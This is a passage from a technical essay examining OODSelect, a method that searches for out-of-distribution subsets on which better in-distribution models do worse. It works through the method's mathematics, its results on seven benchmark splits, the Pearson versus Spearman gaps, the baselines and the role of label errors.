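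Adding photo 3 to photos 5 and 6 still gives a correlation of −0.63. Yet better models do better on photo 3, since only the weakest model gets it wrong. Adding photo 4 instead gives −0.89, even though only the best model gets it right. With four photos, the lowest possible correlation is −0.26, which fails the −0.3 rule. The rule therefore selects photos 4, 5 and 6, half of the data, although better models do worse on only two of the six photos.

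Accuracy on a large selected subset is still an average, so it can hide an ordinary trend just as accuracy on the whole benchmark can hide an inverse one. By the covariance identity, a subset's covariance with ID accuracy is the mean of its examples' covariances, so it is negative whenever the negative covariances outweigh the positive ones. For example, if a subset combines 2,000 examples with a covariance of −0.02 each and almost 4,000 with a covariance of +0.01 each, its correlation with ID accuracy is negative even though nearly two thirds of its examples follow the ordinary trend.

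Adding examples that every model gets wrong, or that every model gets right, can also make a subset larger. This changes the accuracy of all models in the same way, so it doesn't change the correlation, apart from a small effect of the probit transform. If the toy matrix had a seventh photo that all four models got wrong, photos 5, 6 and 7 would still have a correlation of −0.94.

Keeping the largest subset that passes the rule encourages this kind of dilution. Once the search has included every example with a falling trend, it can enlarge S only by adding others, and the rule allows this until the correlation rises to −0.3. The 6–75% that Jarvis quotes from Ghassemi matches the range of sizes of these largest subsets. It measures how large a group with a falling average can be, so the share of examples on which better models do worse may be smaller.

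### Sorting examples by their covariance

If the goal were the lowest covariance instead of the lowest correlation, no search would be necessary. Let c_j be the covariance, across models, between ID accuracy and the results on example j. A subset's covariance is the average of its examples' c_j values, so each example's contribution doesn't depend on which others are chosen. The best subset of size S is therefore the S examples with the lowest c_j.

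These covariances have a simple meaning. If a share p_j of the models gets example j right, then

$$c_j = p_j(1-p_j)\,(\bar{x}_{\text{right}} - \bar{x}_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where x̄_right is the average ID accuracy of the models that get the example right and x̄_wrong the average of those that get it wrong. For photo 6, three of the four models are right, with an average ID accuracy of 70%, and the model that gets it wrong has 90%. The covariance is 0.75 × 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.0375. The factor p_j(1 − p_j) is largest when half of the models are right.

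Sorting also shows how large a subset can be and still have a negative correlation, because covariance and correlation always have the same sign (again ignoring the probit transform). We add examples in order until the running total of c_j reaches zero, which happens after four photos in the toy matrix.

But sorting doesn't always find the lowest correlation. Photos 3 and 4 have the same covariance, 0.0375, so they tie as the third photo to add, but adding photo 4 gives a much lower correlation than adding photo 3. Adding photo 1 also gives a lower correlation than adding photo 3 (−0.77 compared with −0.63), even though photo 1 has a higher covariance, 0.05, and so ranks behind both.

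Salaudeen and colleagues compare OODSelect with random subsets, with the examples that most models get wrong, and with the examples that differ most from the ID data according to CLIP. None of these baselines uses ID accuracy, so beating them doesn't show that a gradient-based search is necessary. Sorting by covariance uses the same information as OODSelect and takes one pass through the matrix, so it would be the natural baseline for measuring how much the more complicated search adds.

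### Dividing by the spread

The correlation is the covariance divided by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of ID accuracy is the same for every subset, but that of OOD accuracy, σ_y, depends on the selection:

$$\sigma_y^2 = \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k} C_{jk}.$$

Both sums run over the selected examples, and C_jk is the covariance between the models' results on examples j and k. Sorting the examples isn't enough, because every pair of selected examples contributes and the effect of adding one example therefore depends on which others are already in the subset.

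Dividing by the spread also allows many weak trends to produce a strong correlation. Suppose that results on each example have a correlation of −0.1 with ID accuracy, and that the remaining variation is unrelated from one example to the next. The correlation on a subset of S such examples is

$$r_S = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2)/S}}, \qquad \rho = -0.1.$$

This gives a correlation of −0.30 for 10 examples, −0.71 for 100 and −0.95 for 1,000. Averaging cancels the unrelated variation and leaves the small shared trend. A large subset can therefore show a correlation close to −1 even when the trend on each example is barely noticeable.

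Chance correlations can add up in the same way. Suppose 1,800 search models answered 6,000 examples at random, so their results were unrelated to ID accuracy. About half of the examples would still have a negative covariance with ID accuracy by chance. The correlation on those 3,000 examples would be about −0.72 for the search models, but about 0 for any other models. A low correlation on the search models is therefore no evidence of a real pattern, so the separate test models in step 3 are essential.

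### The relaxed objective

Formally, OODSelect looks for a selection vector s with one entry s_j for each of the d examples. The entry is 1 if the example is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. A model's accuracy on the subset is

$$y_i(s) = \frac{\sum_j s_j Z_{ij}}{\sum_j s_j},$$

and the problem is

$$\min_{s\in\{0,1\}^d}\; r\big(x,\,y(s)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j s_j = S,$$

where r is the Pearson correlation after the probit transform. Trying every subset is hopeless. The number of ways to choose 1,000 of the 6,122 photographs from camera L46 has more than 1,100 digits.

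Salaudeen and colleagues therefore let each s_j take any value between 0 and 1, and replace the fixed size with a penalty for missing it:

$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\; r\big(x,\,y(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

An example can now be partly in the subset, so a small change in s produces a small change in the correlation, and an optimiser can follow the gradient. The number λ sets how heavily a wrong size is penalised. The correlation ranges only from −1 to 1, while a selection that is 50 examples too large incurs a penalty of 2,500λ, so with a large λ the optimisation would mostly be correcting the size.

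To keep the entries between 0 and 1, the method calculates each from an unrestricted number θ_j with the sigmoid function:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_j}}.$$

The sigmoid maps a θ_j of 0 to 0.5, 4 to 0.98 and −4 to 0.02. The optimiser changes θ_j, and because the sigmoid's slope is s_j(1 − s_j), the same small change in θ_j moves s_j about 14 times as far at 0.5 as at 0.98. An example that is almost fully in or out therefore tends to stay that way.

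The sigmoid doesn't force the entries to be 0 or 1, though. In the toy matrix with S = 1, the best single photo is photo 5, with a correlation of −0.89. Weights of 0.5 on photos 5 and 6 also add up to 1, and they give a correlation of −0.94. Two half-selected photos therefore do better on the relaxed objective than any whole one. Salaudeen and colleagues expect the optimiser to end at nearly binary selections, but they don't describe how to turn any remaining fractions into a subset. One could take the S examples with the largest weights, though that subset could have a higher correlation than the fractional solution.

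The learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's steps, follows a cosine schedule. If the rate starts at η_max and ends at zero after T steps, it is

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

at step t. It is still at 85% of its starting value after a quarter of the steps, at 50% halfway and at 15% after three quarters. Early steps are therefore large enough to change the selection substantially, and late steps only refine it. Salaudeen and colleagues also adjust λ with a cosine schedule, but don't state its direction or range. Methods of this kind usually increase the penalty over time, so that the optimiser first looks for a low correlation and then settles on the right size.

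Two other details matter for reimplementing the method. The main text of the paper lists the optimiser as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, but the appendix describes stochastic gradient descent with several random restarts. The squared penalty can also leave the total slightly away from S, although the appendix calls it "exact", meaning that a large enough λ makes the best solution meet the size requirement exactly. The deviation arises because a squared penalty is flat at the target, so the correlation term can still shift the total, and it shrinks as λ grows. Penalties with a sharp corner at the target, such as the absolute difference, are generally exact.

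### The gradient for one example

The gradient shows which examples the optimiser adds and which it removes. Ignore the probit transform and write K for the current total weight, the sum of all s_j. Differentiating the correlation with respect to the weight of example j gives

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial s_j} = \frac{\sigma_j}{K\,\sigma_y}\,\big(\rho_j - r\,q_j\big),$$

where

- σ_j is the standard deviation of the models' results on example j;
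- ρ_j is the correlation between ID accuracy and those results;
- q_j is the correlation between accuracy on the current selection and those results.

The optimiser raises weights with a negative gradient and lowers those with a positive one. The factor 1/K reduces each example's effect as the selection grows. An example that all models get right or all get wrong has a σ_j of 0 and therefore no gradient.

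The term ρ_j is the obvious part. If better models do worse on an example, ρ_j is negative and giving the example more weight tends to lower the correlation. The term r q_j corrects for the examples already selected. With photos 5 and 6 selected, the values for the other photos are as follows:

| Photo | Models that get it right | Own covariance | Gradient | Correlation after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
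| 1 or 2 | C, D | 0.050 | +0.02 | −0.77 |
| 3 | B, C, D | 0.0375 | +0.15 | −0.63 |
| 4 | D | 0.0375 | −0.02 | −0.89 |

Photo 4 has a negative gradient, so giving it a little weight lowers the correlation even though only the best model gets it right. On photos 5 and 6, accuracy stays at 100% from model A to model B and then falls by 50 points at each step. With a weight of 0.25 on photo 4, the accuracies become 89%, 89%, 44% and 11%. The overall fall is smaller, but the points are closer to a straight line, so the correlation goes from −0.944 to −0.948. Pearson correlation is stronger when the points lie closer to a line, so the search can give weight to an example with an ordinary trend if doing so improves the fit.

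The penalty adds −2λ(S − K) to the gradient of every example. If the selection is too small, this term pushes all weights up by the same amount before the sigmoid's slope scales each step. The penalty therefore mainly determines how many examples are selected, while the correlation determines which ones. When the selection in the toy example grows from two photos to three, photo 4 has the lowest gradient and is also the best photo to add.

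Restoring the probit transform gives models with extreme accuracies more influence, because each model's contribution is multiplied by the slope of the transform. That slope is 2.5 at an accuracy of 50%, 5.7 at 90% and 37.5 at 99%. A few models that get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong on the current selection can therefore dominate the gradient, especially when the subset is small.

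Spotlight also uses gradients, but it moves a single ball through representation space, so the examples it selects are always neighbours. OODSelect has a separate weight for each of up to 146,722 examples and does not use the inputs. Its objective does not require the selected examples to resemble each other.

### Why the best subset is not guaranteed

A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two points is never above the same weighted average of its values at those points. Gradient descent with suitable steps can't get stuck in a poor local minimum of such a function. The correlation isn't convex. Photo 1 alone has a correlation of +0.89 and photo 6 alone has −0.77, so their average is +0.06. Giving each photo a weight of 0.5 produces a correlation of +0.26, which is above that average.

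The relaxed problem is easier than this suggests once the correlation is negative. Ignoring the probit transform, if two selections have the same total weight and each has a correlation of, say, −0.5 or lower, so does any blend of them. This is because the blend's covariance is a weighted average of the two covariances, while its spread is at most the same weighted average of the two spreads. So an optimiser with a negative correlation and a fixed total weight can always improve by moving towards a better selection, if one exists. The harder parts are reaching a negative correlation from equal weights, where it is usually positive, and turning the fractional weights into a subset at the end.

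Salaudeen and colleagues prove that a small change in the weights can change the correlation only by a limited amount, as long as the models' accuracies on the selection keep some minimum spread. Without that spread, a small change can have a large effect. In the toy example, every model gets exactly two of photos 1, 4, 5 and 6 right, so the correlation on those photos is undefined, and the slightest change in one weight decides whether it becomes positive or negative.

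They also prove a limit on how much adding one example to a subset of S examples can change the correlation. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/(S + 1), and is about 6,750/(S + 1) if all accuracies are between 10% and 90%. A correlation can never change by more than 2, so this limit is uninformative for subsets of fewer than about 3,400 examples.

#### Greedy selection

A simpler approach would be to begin with the best single example, then repeatedly add whichever example lowers the correlation most. This is called greedy selection. It can miss the best subset even in a tiny case. Suppose the four models have the same ID accuracies as before and there are three photographs:

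- photo P, which models A and B get right;
- photo Q, which only model A gets right;
- photo R, which models A, B and C get right.

Photo P has the lowest correlation on its own (−0.89, against −0.77 for the others), so greedy selection takes it first. Adding any other photo then brings the correlation to −0.944. Photos Q and R together reach −0.949, because A gets both right, B and C each get one right, and D gets neither. The example shows that greedy selection isn't always optimal, but the difference is too small to show that it works badly.

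*Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) explains that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for the same number of items if the function is monotone and submodular. Monotone means that adding an item never makes the result worse, and submodular means that an item adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. The guarantee doesn't apply to the correlation, which isn't monotone because adding an example to a good subset can make it worse.

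Salaudeen and colleagues show with three columns that it isn't submodular either. One column equals ID accuracy, another is uncorrelated with it, and a third is a copy of the first. Adding the copy to the first column alone gains nothing because the correlation is already 1. Adding it to the first two columns together raises the correlation, so the copy is worth more to the larger set. The paper gives this rise as 1/2 to 2/3, but these values are wrong if the columns have equal variances. The correlation of (x₁ + x₂)/2 with x₁ is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, and after adding the copy it is 2/√5, or about 0.89. The gain is 0.19 instead of 0.17, and the conclusion stands. (OODSelect wants low correlations, but reversing the sign of the first column and its copy gives the same argument for falling trends.)

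Greedy selection can still work well on a problem without these properties. The closest well-studied case is choosing a few variables for a linear regression to maximise R², the share of the target's variance that those variables explain. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) expresses this problem in terms of each variable's covariance with the target and the covariances among the variables, the same quantities that determine the OODSelect correlation.

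Greedy selection can fail completely on that problem. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016) gives an example with three variables, of which the user may choose two. One variable is useless alone but exactly cancels the irrelevant part of another, so the two together predict the target perfectly. The third variable looks best at first, so greedy selection takes it and misses the perfect pair. A number z controls how well the variables predict the target individually. With z = 0.1, greedy selection reaches an R² of about 0.05, while the best pair has an R² of 1. As z approaches 0, so does the greedy R².

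Such cases seem unusual in practice. In *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011), Das and Kempe define a "submodularity ratio" that measures how close a function is to submodular, and prove that greedy selection has a guarantee whenever the ratio is bounded away from zero. They argue that this helps explain why greedy selection performs well on real data, even when the variables are strongly correlated.

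Their guarantee doesn't transfer directly to OODSelect because a regression can give each chosen variable its own coefficient, even a negative one, whereas accuracy weights every selected example equally. Also, their simplest lower bound on the ratio, the smallest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix, is zero whenever there are more examples than models, as in most of these benchmarks. Greedy selection may not be optimal, since the objective isn't submodular, but whether it does worse than gradient descent on real correctness matrices would have to be tested, and gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best subset either.

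### Models and computing time

Creating the rows of the matrix takes most of the effort. For images, Salaudeen and colleagues used more than 35 network designs and varied the data augmentation (random changes to the training images). For CivilComments, they trained language models from BERT to the small version of GPT-2, including variants of BERT for legal, financial and biomedical text.

| Dataset | Models trained | Models for the search (60%) | GPU hours |
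|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 1,080 | 286 |
| PACS | 2,804 | 1,682 | 109 |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 2,520 | 183 |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 1,788 | 292 |
| Camelyon | 944 | 566 | 350 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 426 | 106 |
| Total | 13,438 | 8,062 | 1,326 |

Camelyon appears once because the same models serve for both of its OOD hospitals.

Salaudeen and colleagues judged that they had enough models when adding more changed the correlation on the whole OOD set by less than 1%. This took about 1,010 models for VLCS and 610 for Camelyon. Camelyon's 944 models are only about one and a half times the 610 needed, and the 566 used for the search are fewer than 610, although the paper says that all its experiments far exceed the threshold.

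The criterion is also a poor guide to how many models the search requires. Adding one model hardly changes a correlation over hundreds of others, whatever the data look like. A stable correlation over the whole OOD set doesn't prevent the search from fitting chance patterns, since the search adjusts up to 146,722 weights using only a few hundred or a few thousand models. Comparing the correlation on the search models with the correlation on the test models would measure this overfitting directly.

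The variety of the models matters as well as their number. A random split puts closely related models, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, in both the search group and the test group, which makes the final test easier. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which each family of designs appears in only one group.

The 1,326 GPU hours equal about 55 days on one NVIDIA RTX A6000, or a week on eight. It isn't clear what they cover, because the paper reports hours per "experiment unit" without defining the unit. If the total included all training, it would average six minutes per model, which seems short for large networks. The search itself should take comparatively little compute, because each step mainly multiplies the correctness matrix by the selection vector. For Terra Incognita's search models, this multiplication involves about 11 million multiplications, a tiny amount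 of work for a modern GPU.

Salaudeen and colleagues published their code and the selected subsets, so a developer can test a new model on those subsets without repeating this work. But applying OODSelect to a new benchmark requires training a new population of models, and the compute needed depends on the size of the training data and the networks.

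## What the search found on seven benchmark splits

On every one of the seven pairs of ID and OOD data, OODSelect found a subset that satisfies the −0.3 rule, though the subsets range from 6% to 77% of the OOD set. Salaudeen and colleagues measured these correlations on models that the search hadn't used:

| Dataset | Whole set, Pearson | Whole set, Spearman | Largest subset at −0.3 or lower | Subset, Pearson | Subset, Spearman |
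|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.84 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 0.90 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 0.61 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
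| PACS | 0.81 | 0.67 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The results are much stronger for some rows than for others, and the size of the subset is a poor guide to which.

### The chest X-rays

The X-rays provide the best evidence, but the largest subset isn't the best place to look for it. Smaller subsets show a far clearer reversal:

| Images selected | Share of the OOD set | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs in which the better model does worse |
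|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14% | −0.99 | −0.99 | 96% |
| 40,000 | 56% | −0.97 | −0.98 | 94% |
| 50,000 | 70% | −0.83 | −0.87 | 84% |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 | 61% |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.18 | 44% |
| 65,000 | 91% | 0.46 | 0.56 | 30% |
| 71,433 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 18% |

The last column is an estimate. Take two models at random and ask how often the one with higher ID accuracy has lower accuracy on the subset. If the two accuracies follow a joint normal distribution after some rescaling, the answer depends only on the Spearman correlation ρ:

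$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right).$$

On the 55,000 images, picking the model with the higher ID accuracy is the wrong choice about three times in five, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin. The Spearman correlation of −0.32 is therefore weak support for Jarvis's statement that some of the best models were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the new hospital. The statement is much easier to defend on 40,000 images, which are still more than half of the data, because the order of the models is almost completely reversed there.

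The trend over all 71,433 images is positive, so accuracy on the 16,433 images outside the largest subset must rise more than three times as steeply as it falls on the 55,000 inside it (ignoring the probit transform). The results table lists correlations but not slopes, so it doesn't show how steeply accuracy falls on the subset.

Salaudeen and colleagues give the correlation for the 55,000 images as −0.60 in a figure caption but −0.46 in their table. Both values satisfy the rule. For citation, the table has the advantage of listing all sizes and both kinds of correlation.

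### The other splits

On CivilComments, the largest qualifying subset tested has 25,000 comments and a correlation of −0.96. Salaudeen and colleagues next tried 50,000 comments, where the correlation is +0.98. The size limit for a qualifying subset must lie between 47% and 95% of the comments, so the table probably understates how large a subset could be. Their abstract describes subsets with "more than half" of an OOD set, but among the sizes they tested, only the X-rays have a qualifying subset that large.

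PACS is at the other extreme. Its best correlation at any size is −0.48, on ten sketches, and at 250 sketches the correlation is exactly at the cut-off. The text of the paper is more favourable than the table here. The text gives correlations of −0.33 on 8% of the sketches and 0.01 on 60%, but the table gives those values for 100 sketches (3%) and 750 sketches (19%). At around 60%, the correlation in the table is about 0.5.

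How precise is a value such as −0.30? Salaudeen and colleagues use Fisher intervals, which give the range of correlations compatible with a sample of n models:

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

The table labels the figure in brackets after each correlation as a standard error over 100 resamplings. It is probably the distance from r to the lower end of a 95% Fisher interval with n = 100, because the values match. For PACS, that interval would run from −0.47 to −0.11. The PACS test group should contain about 561 models, which would narrow the interval to between −0.37 and −0.22. The narrower interval assumes the models are independent, but many are closely related. The correlation on these 250 sketches is probably negative, but the data aren't enough to tell whether it is below −0.3.

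Loosening the limit on the Pearson correlation to 0.3 gives larger subsets, and ID accuracy is still of little use for ranking models on them. The largest include 3,750 photographs from camera L46 (61%), 75,000 patches from hospital 5 (51%) and 2,000 of the PACS sketches (51%). A developer who chose a wildlife classifier by ID accuracy would therefore get poor guidance on most of the L46 photographs.

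A correlation can turn negative because strong models do worse on the selected examples, because weak models do better on them, or both. On VLCS, models with relatively low ID accuracy did better on the selected photographs than on the whole OOD set, and those with high ID accuracy did worse. Accuracy on the selected examples also varies by dataset, with some models near or below chance on Terra Incognita and all models above chance on Camelyon.

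### Where Pearson and Spearman disagree

The success of weak models matters because a handful of them can determine a Pearson correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues also computed Spearman correlations to check for this, and report that their conclusions don't change. That is true for the chest X-rays, which they use as their example, and for CivilComments, where the Spearman correlation on the largest subset is −0.73.

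This doesn't hold for hospital 5 or PACS. On the 60,000 patches from hospital 5, Pearson is −0.62 and Spearman is +0.28. Other sizes give similar results. Pearson is below −0.3 at 20 of the sizes tested for this hospital, and Spearman is positive at 15 of those 20.

An invented example shows how such a result can arise. Eight models have ID accuracies of 88%, 89% and so on up to 95%, and in the same order they get 80%, 81% and so on up to 87% on the selected patches. A ninth model, whose training failed, answers "normal" to almost everything. Its ID accuracy is 50%, but it gets 99% of the selected patches right because nearly all of them happen to be normal tissue. Across the nine models, the Pearson correlation is −0.87 after the probit transform, while the Spearman correlation is +0.40. The search can therefore produce a negative Pearson correlation by selecting patches that suit a broken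 model, even if no competent model uses a shortcut.

Whether this is what happened at hospital 5 is unknown. One could test it by removing the models with very low ID accuracy and running the search again, or by checking whether the selected patches contain an unusual share of one class. (On the X-rays that share barely changes, from 38% "No Finding" in the full set to 39% in the subset, so this explanation is unlikely there.)

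Terra Incognita is a milder case. Salaudeen and colleagues use 1,000 of its photographs, from L46, as the opening example of their method. The Pearson correlation on these photographs is −0.77, but the Spearman correlation is −0.22, which is weak by their own standard. On 1,500 photographs, the Spearman correlation is the stronger of the two, at −0.54 compared with −0.40 for Pearson. The larger subset is the better illustration, even though its Pearson correlation is weaker.

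A stricter rule would require both correlations to be −0.3 or lower. The largest subsets that pass are:

| Dataset | Pearson only | Both correlations | Share of the OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 25,000 | 25,000 | 47% |
| VLCS | 800 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 30,000 | 23% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 10% |
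| PACS | 250 | 20 | 0.5% |

Under the stricter rule, the subsets for five of the seven splits barely change. Hospital 5 loses three quarters of its subset, and PACS keeps only 20 sketches, too few to draw conclusions from. The rule is somewhat unfair to the method, because the search minimised Pearson correlation, not Spearman. A search that minimised Spearman might find larger subsets for Hospital 5 and PACS.

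The wording of the main claim also differs between versions of the paper. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that the positive correlation is "often an artifact" of mixing different kinds of examples, but in the conference proceedings they write that it "can be an artifact". The more cautious wording fits better, because seven splits of popular benchmarks, two of them from the same dataset, can show that the effect occurs but not how often.

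### Random, unusual and difficult examples

Reasonably large random subsets have about the same correlation as the whole OOD set, so subset size alone doesn't explain the low correlations the search found. In small random subsets the correlation is lower (0.19 for ten X-rays, 0.59 for 100) because each model's score is mostly noise, but it doesn't become strongly negative.

The search does not seem to be simply picking images that look unlike the training data. On the OOD images that differ most from the ID data according to CLIP, the correlations were often positive, and sometimes higher than on random images. On ten such PACS sketches, for example, the correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.37 for a random ten. CLIP distance depends only on what an image looks like, so it doesn't directly measure whether a feature that predicted the label in training still predicts it.

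The third baseline consists of the examples that most models get wrong, and it is the one that deserves the closest look. In each cell below, the Pearson correlation comes first and the Spearman correlation second:

| Dataset | Size | OODSelect | Most misclassified | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 7,500 | −0.98 / −0.96 | −0.44 / −0.30 | 0.84 / 0.83 |
| CivilComments | 5,000 | −0.98 / −0.76 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.47 |
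| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 5,000 | −0.99 / −0.93 | −0.32 / −0.31 | 0.99 / 0.77 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 500 | −0.87 / +0.33 | −0.51 / −0.63 | 0.82 / 0.36 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 5,000 | −0.43 / +0.40 | −0.44 / −0.63 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,000 | −0.77 / −0.22 | −0.24 / −0.12 | 0.89 / 0.61 |
| VLCS | 800 | −0.33 / −0.43 | −0.23 / −0.26 | 0.94 / 0.51 |
| PACS | 250 | −0.30 / +0.35 | 0.19 / −0.04 | 0.79 / 0.70 |

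The correlations for CivilComments are exactly 0.00 on both measures at every size from 10 to 5,000, which a weak trend would be very unlikely to produce. Probably every model gets every one of these comments wrong, so all models have the same accuracy, 0%, and the correlation is undefined. The program presumably records this as 0. The same zeros appear for up to 1,000 X-rays, 1,000 patches from hospital 4 and 250 photographs from L46.

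If this inference is right, every model tested fails on the same set of comments, more than 9% of the total. The baseline would also be uninformative at these sizes, because it couldn't have shown a trend in either direction. Adding examples that every model fails barely affects a correlation, so all 5,000 of these comments could be among the 25,000 that OODSelect selected. They would make up a fifth of that subset without contributing to its falling trend.

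Where the baseline of most misclassified examples is informative, its correlation isn't always near zero. It reaches −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays and −0.51 for 500 patches from hospital 5. On those two splits, a list of hard examples would also pass the −0.3 rule, at up to 10,000 examples each. On most splits, OODSelect's Pearson correlations are far lower than the baseline's, and Salaudeen and colleagues conclude from the comparison that their method doesn't confuse spurious correlations with general difficulty.

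At hospital 5, choosing the hardest patches arguably works better than the OODSelect search. With 5,000 patches, the Pearson correlations are nearly equal, but the Spearman correlation is −0.63 for the hardest patches and +0.40 for OODSelect's. The hardest patches are therefore a better starting point for anyone who wants a set from hospital 5 on which better models tend to do worse. The two methods are also close on VLCS. With 250 photographs, the Pearson correlation is −0.27 for OODSelect and −0.25 for the hard examples, and with 1,000 it is slightly lower for the hard examples.

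### Jumps between neighbouring sizes

One would expect the lowest achievable correlation to change smoothly as the subset grows. In several places it doesn't:

| Dataset | Smaller size | Middle size | Larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | −0.90 (20) | +0.40 (50) | −0.58 (100) |
| VLCS | −0.90 (20) | −0.07 (50) | −0.82 (100) |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | −0.91 (1,000) | +0.07 (2,500) | −0.99 (5,000) |
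| Camelyon, hospital 5 | −0.71 (40,000) | −0.20 (45,000) | −0.66 (50,000) |

These jumps are far too large to be chance variation among the test models. A lack of suitable examples can't explain them either. At hospital 4, the 5,000 selected patches have a correlation of −0.99. Using a random half of them would typically shift each model's accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, so those 2,500 patches must also have a strongly negative correlation unless the models' accuracies are almost identical. A good subset of 2,500 therefore existed, but the search returned one with a correlation of +0.07.

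Either the optimiser got stuck, or it overfitted by finding examples that suited the search models but didn't carry over to the test models. The results table has correlations only for the test models, so it doesn't show which happened. Overfitting is quite plausible for a subset of 50 photographs but harder to believe for 45,000 patches.

A single weak result therefore isn't evidence that no subset exists. Someone who had tested only 50 photographs from L46 would have concluded that accuracy on the line holds there. For the same reason, an ideal search under the same rule could find subsets at least as large as those in the first table. When the result at one size is out of line with its neighbours, it would be sensible to repeat the search from several starting points and to include a random part of the next larger subset among the candidates.

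### Models of other designs

Nearly all of these correlations come from a random split of the models, so closely related models can be in both the search group and the test group. When Salaudeen and colleagues kept each family of designs within a single group, the strength of the correlations changed, but they report that the conclusions did not. Their example is the chest X-rays, which they describe as the strongest case of accuracy on the inverse line. This is good evidence that the X-ray result doesn't depend on one family of networks, but it is less reassuring about PACS or hospital 5, where the correlations were already weak.

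They expect some weakening because different designs may learn different shortcuts or rely on the same shortcut to different degrees. If so, the released subsets are partly specific to the networks used to find them, and a new kind of model may not follow the falling trend.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models are such a new kind. They can classify images "zero-shot", without any training on the task, by choosing the class name that best fits the picture. Salaudeen and colleagues tested them on the selected subsets and generally found strongly positive correlations with ID accuracy. Even the weakest were well above zero:

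| Dataset | Weakest correlation |
|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.62 |
| PACS | 0.78 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 |
| Camelyon | 1.00 |

Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are immune to the shortcuts that mislead ordinary classifiers. The ID set and the selected subset may both be unfamiliar to these models or, since most of the datasets are public, both familiar. Either way, the comparison doesn't test a shift from a familiar source to an unfamiliar one, which is where a learned shortcut would fail.

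The value of 1.00 for Camelyon calls for extra caution. General-purpose models may have learned very little about tissue slides, and some might give nearly the same answer for every patch. If the same class is more common in both sets, a model's accuracy on each would depend mainly on how often it predicts that class. The two accuracies would then rise and fall together even if no model could recognise a tumour.

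The positive trends still make it less likely that the subsets consist mainly of labelling mistakes. If most of the selected images had the wrong label, a vision-language model that was better at recognising the objects would score lower on them, just like an ordinary classifier, and the correlation should be negative. It is positive on VLCS, PACS and Terra Incognita, where these models can be expected to recognise the contents. The trends don't rule out a minority of mistakes.

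### Work by other teams

As of October 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication of these results or an evaluation of new models on the released subsets. The most similar work is *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for vision-language models that also uses several models to select its examples.

Lin and colleagues look for objects that are weakly connected to the rest of the picture or appear in an unusual form, because the training data of most vision-language models are unknown and data from a new source can't be assumed to be out-of-distribution. Models that score how well a text fits an image flag the candidates. Objects flagged by all of these models go into a hard set, those flagged by only some go into an easier one, and people then check the selection. The benchmark has about 18,000 hard and 22,000 easier yes-or-no questions. The ten vision-language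 models tested performed notably worse on it than on ordinary images, although the objects belong to common categories.

Selecting examples that are difficult for several models is closer to the most-misclassified baseline than to OODSelect, because the selection doesn't depend on which models are better on familiar data. The benchmark can therefore show that current models have trouble with such objects. To find out whether models that do better on familiar data have more trouble, a team would still have to compare the models' rankings on the two kinds of image.

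## Telling a learned shortcut from a wrong label or an arbitrary selection

A model that relies on a shortcut makes mistakes where the shortcut fails. Wrong labels produce a similar pattern of errors without any shortcut. Better models appear to do worse on mislabeled examples because they give the true answer more often and are marked wrong for it. OODSelect uses only the correctness matrix and the models' ID accuracies, so it can't distinguish between these two causes.

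### How wrong labels produce a falling trend

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics for language models. A car costs $20,000 and loses value at a constant rate of 21% per year for three years. The answer key gives $7,400, which comes from subtracting 21% of the original price each year. A model that uses the usual method, subtracting 21% of the remaining value each year, gets about $9,861 and is marked wrong.

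In a task with two classes, a model that gives the true answer with probability p matches a wrong label with probability 1 − p. If a share m of the labels is wrong, and the model does equally well on all examples, its recorded accuracy is

$$(1-m)\,p + m\,(1-p) = m + (1-2m)\,p.$$

This falls as p rises only if more than half of the labels are wrong. With ten classes and mistakes spread evenly over them, more than 90% would have to be wrong. Label errors therefore seem unlikely to explain a large subset.

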